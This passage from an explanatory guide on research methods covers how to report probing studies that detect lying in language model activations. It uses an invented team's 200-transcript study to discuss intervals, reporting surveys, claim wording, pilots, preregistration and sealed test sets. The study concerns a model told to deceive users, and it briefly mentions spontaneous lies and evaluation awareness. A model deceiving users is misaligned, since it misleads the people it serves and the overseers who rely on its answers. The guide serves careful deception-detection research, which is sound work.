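Bowyer and colleagues later tested Miller's recommendation in simulations and found that, on small datasets, neither the clustered nor the ordinary intervals contained the true value as often as they should. They prefer a Bayesian model that gives each group its own accuracy.

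Kapoor and colleagues deliberately take no side in unresolved disputes about methods. Their checklist calls for uncertainty estimates and an explanation of how they were calculated, so a team could satisfy it with an interval that Bowyer and colleagues would reject. Readers could notice the problem from the explanation and, if the paper also gives the counts, calculate a better interval.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is mainly about a problem that fuller reporting can't solve, which is that several incompatible explanations may fit the same data. For this reason, it calls ruling out results that also appear in random networks "a very low bar". For example, even a perfect description of the 200 transcripts would not show whether the invented team's probes detect lying or the instruction to lie. The paper recommends testing a finding against explicit alternatives, so researchers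 reporting a probing experiment should also name the main rival explanations and say which ones their design can rule out.

### How often papers comply

Surveys have found large gaps in reporting. Kapoor and colleagues cite one by Gundersen and Kjensmo, who checked 400 papers from leading artificial-intelligence conferences against a list of reproducibility criteria. No paper met all the criteria, and papers generally met 20% to 30% of them. Another survey covered 1,792 biomedical papers whose authors had promised to share their data on request, and in 93% of cases they did not.

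Null distributions are also uncommon in brain imaging, where researchers train classifiers on brain activity much as others train probes on a language model's activations. Varoquaux estimated from keyword searches that 15% of studies in one branch of this work and 30% in another used permutation tests. The estimates are rough because a paper can contain the word "permutation" without reporting such a test.

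Loconte and colleagues found that only 24% of classifiers in research on lying had been tested on a separate dataset. On average, predicted accuracy was 4.7 percentage points lower in such tests than in cross-validation. Only 12% of reports used tasks in which researchers could check whether each statement was true, and another 9% gave no information about how the researchers knew. The real gaps are probably larger, because Loconte and colleagues had excluded 28 reports for poor reporting.

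Checklists seem to encourage researchers to share their code and data. In 2018, around half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, came with both. The next year, the organisers introduced a checklist that recommended including them, and the share rose above 75%. There was no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed. Having the files doesn't guarantee that they work. The editors of a special journal issue spent 13 months trying to reproduce its 12 papers from their code and data, and succeeded with seven.

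None of these surveys covers probes trained on language models, so how well that field complies remains an open question.

### Wording for the five kinds of claim

The table gives suitable wording for each kind of claim, using results from the invented study and its follow-ups.

| Claim | Design and result | Suitable wording | Overclaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 200 transcripts from 20 scenarios, with whole scenarios held out; 140 correct | "The probes were right 70% of the time on new scenarios of this type (95% interval 54% to 82%)." | "The probe detects lies with 70% accuracy." |
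| Comparison | Two layers chosen in advance and tested on the same 200 independent transcripts; 140 and 130 correct | "Layer 20 scored 5 points higher (95% interval −0.3 to 10.3), too little to rank the layers." | "Layer 20 represents lying better than layer 10." |
| Absence | A score near chance, from a pipeline that finds an artificial signal of known strength 80% of the time | "The probes found no signal, and would probably have found one as strong as the artificial signal and similar in form." | "The model does not represent lying." |
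| Transfer | Training on four kinds of lie and testing on the fifth, in rotation | "Accuracy on each unseen kind was as follows", with all five results and their intervals | "The probe detects lying in general." |
| Rate | 100,000 ordinary replies, with random samples of 250 flagged and 250 unflagged replies read by hand | "The model probably lied in 1.8% to 3.6% of these replies." | "The model lies in 6% of replies." |

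Comparisons between methods need extra care because a researcher who favors one method can usually find a dataset on which it performs best. Varoquaux recommends testing methods on several datasets, which he considers the only sound approach at the sample sizes common in brain imaging. He admits that he has not always done this, and that he and his colleagues could not reproduce the benefits of one of their own algorithms on other data.

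Suppose the invented team's draft abstract says that "the model knows when it is lying". "Knows" suggests that the model can use the information, but a probe can detect information that the model encodes and never uses. "When" suggests that individual cases can be identified reliably, but the probes were wrong about 60 of the 200 transcripts. "Lying" covers every kind of lie, but the dataset contains only false answers that the model was instructed to give.

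Before rewriting the claim, the team reruns its analysis with whole scenarios held out and the layer chosen inside the training folds. In this invented example, the probes still classify 140 transcripts correctly, and the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the model classifies 132 correctly. The team could then write:

> Linear probes classified 140 of 200 transcripts correctly (70%, 95% interval 54% to 82%) in scenarios absent from their training data. The transcripts are answers to factual questions, and a system prompt told the model whether to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. Probes on an untrained copy of the model classified 132 correctly. The study did not include lies told without instruction, and it did not test whether the model uses the information the probes detect.

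The abstract could say, "The model's activations contain some information that separates instructed lies from honest answers, but the wording of the prompts and replies may explain most of it." The 200 transcripts support this claim, though it is less exciting than the original.

### When a small study is enough

Strict standards could discourage pilot studies, which are often the only way to find out whether a larger study is worth running. A pilot can show whether the labelling instructions work, how strongly transcripts from one scenario resemble each other and how often two probes disagree. The team needs all of this to plan the larger study, and none of it requires a precise estimate of accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues allow for such work, noting that researchers may start from a theory, start from a dataset or move between the two, and that they should report which approach they took.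 Pilots can mislead readers when a best score appears in an abstract without the word "pilot", or when teams write up only the pilots that went well.

A team that expects a large effect can also show that it exists with very few labelled examples. A probe with a true accuracy of 95% has a 94% chance of getting at least seven of eight balanced transcripts right, while a probe that guesses has a 3.5% chance. If the true accuracy were 60%, the team would need about 150 transcripts for an 80% chance of beating guesswork in a test at the 5% level. But seven out of eight gives a Wilson interval of 53% to 98%, so the size of the effect remains very uncertain. The result also doesn't show what the probe detects, and surface differences between classes often produce very large effects. In the study of evaluation awareness described earlier, counting words was enough for an accuracy of 96%.

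A more fundamental objection is that error bars can make unrepresentative data look trustworthy. Kapoor and colleagues point out that adding examples from an unrepresentative source narrows the interval without reducing the bias. Suppose the invented probe is right 70% of the time on instructed lies and honest replies, but only 55% of the time when the lies are spontaneous. If it gets 28 of 40 transcripts from the original dataset right, the interval is 55% to 82%, which just includes the accuracy on spontaneous lies. If it gets 7,000 of 10,000 right, the interval is 69.1% to 70.9%, which excludes that accuracy and so is more misleading to a reader interested in spontaneous lies.

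It would be better to keep the interval and state the population next to it, as the rewritten claim does, because without the interval this reader would see only "70%". It would also help to use some of the labels on spontaneous lies. Forty of those would give a wide interval, but it would be more useful than the narrow one because it would measure the relevant accuracy.

### Preregistration and sealed test sets

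A team that preregisters a study publishes its plan before seeing the results. For a classifier study, Loconte and colleagues recommend that the plan state the research questions and how the team will train and evaluate the classifier. The plan can also include freezing the trained classifier and testing it on newly collected data. Preregistration helps readers distinguish an exploratory pilot from a test of a prediction, and it limits researchers' freedom to choose a layer or metric after seeing the scores.

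Researchers can still change a preregistered plan, as long as they say so. Loconte and colleagues preregistered their own review and planned for two people to code every report independently. There were so many reports that, after a trial on 42, they divided the rest among three people. The published paper explains the change, so readers can decide whether it matters.

Preregistration is less convincing when the data already exist, because the researchers may have seen them or read about other people's results. More than half of the reports in the deception review (56%) reanalysed existing datasets. Such studies are better protected by a sealed test set, where someone outside the team keeps the labels and the team submits its predictions once. Shared tasks, in which several groups work on the same problem and dataset, can use this arrangement. Varoquaux describes a related practice in clinical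 trials, where statisticians often work without seeing some of the labels.

A sealed test set protects the result only if the team uses it once. A team that submits predictions from 32 layers and reports the best score has turned the test set into a validation set. The reusable holdout is a technique for consulting the same test set repeatedly, and it limits this overfitting by restricting what the team learns each time. If the training and test scores are close, it returns only the training score. Otherwise, it returns the test score with noise added. Varoquaux points out that the technique doesn't make a small test set any more precise. It doesn't support conclusions beyond a threshold that depends on the width of the confidence interval, which is wide when there are few examples.

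A sealed test set taken from a small dataset can also be too small to give a precise result. If the invented team set aside four of its 20 scenarios, it would have 40 test transcripts, but with a correlation of 0.5 within scenarios they would provide only about as much information as seven independent ones. An accuracy of 70% would then have an interval of 35% to 91%. The team would do better to treat all 200 transcripts as a pilot and fit one final probe to them. It could then freeze the probe, including its layer and threshold, and preregister a test on new data. With one transcript from each of 78 new scenarios, it could measure an accuracy near 70% to within about 10 points. If it can label more transcripts, it could test the same frozen probe on a different kind of lie.

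Public registration lets others see that a study took place and ask what happened to it, but it doesn't ensure that a disappointing result gets published. With a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the result, so the decision can't depend on whether the probe beats chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists registered reports among the reforms that psychology and the social sciences adopted after many of their published findings failed to replicate.
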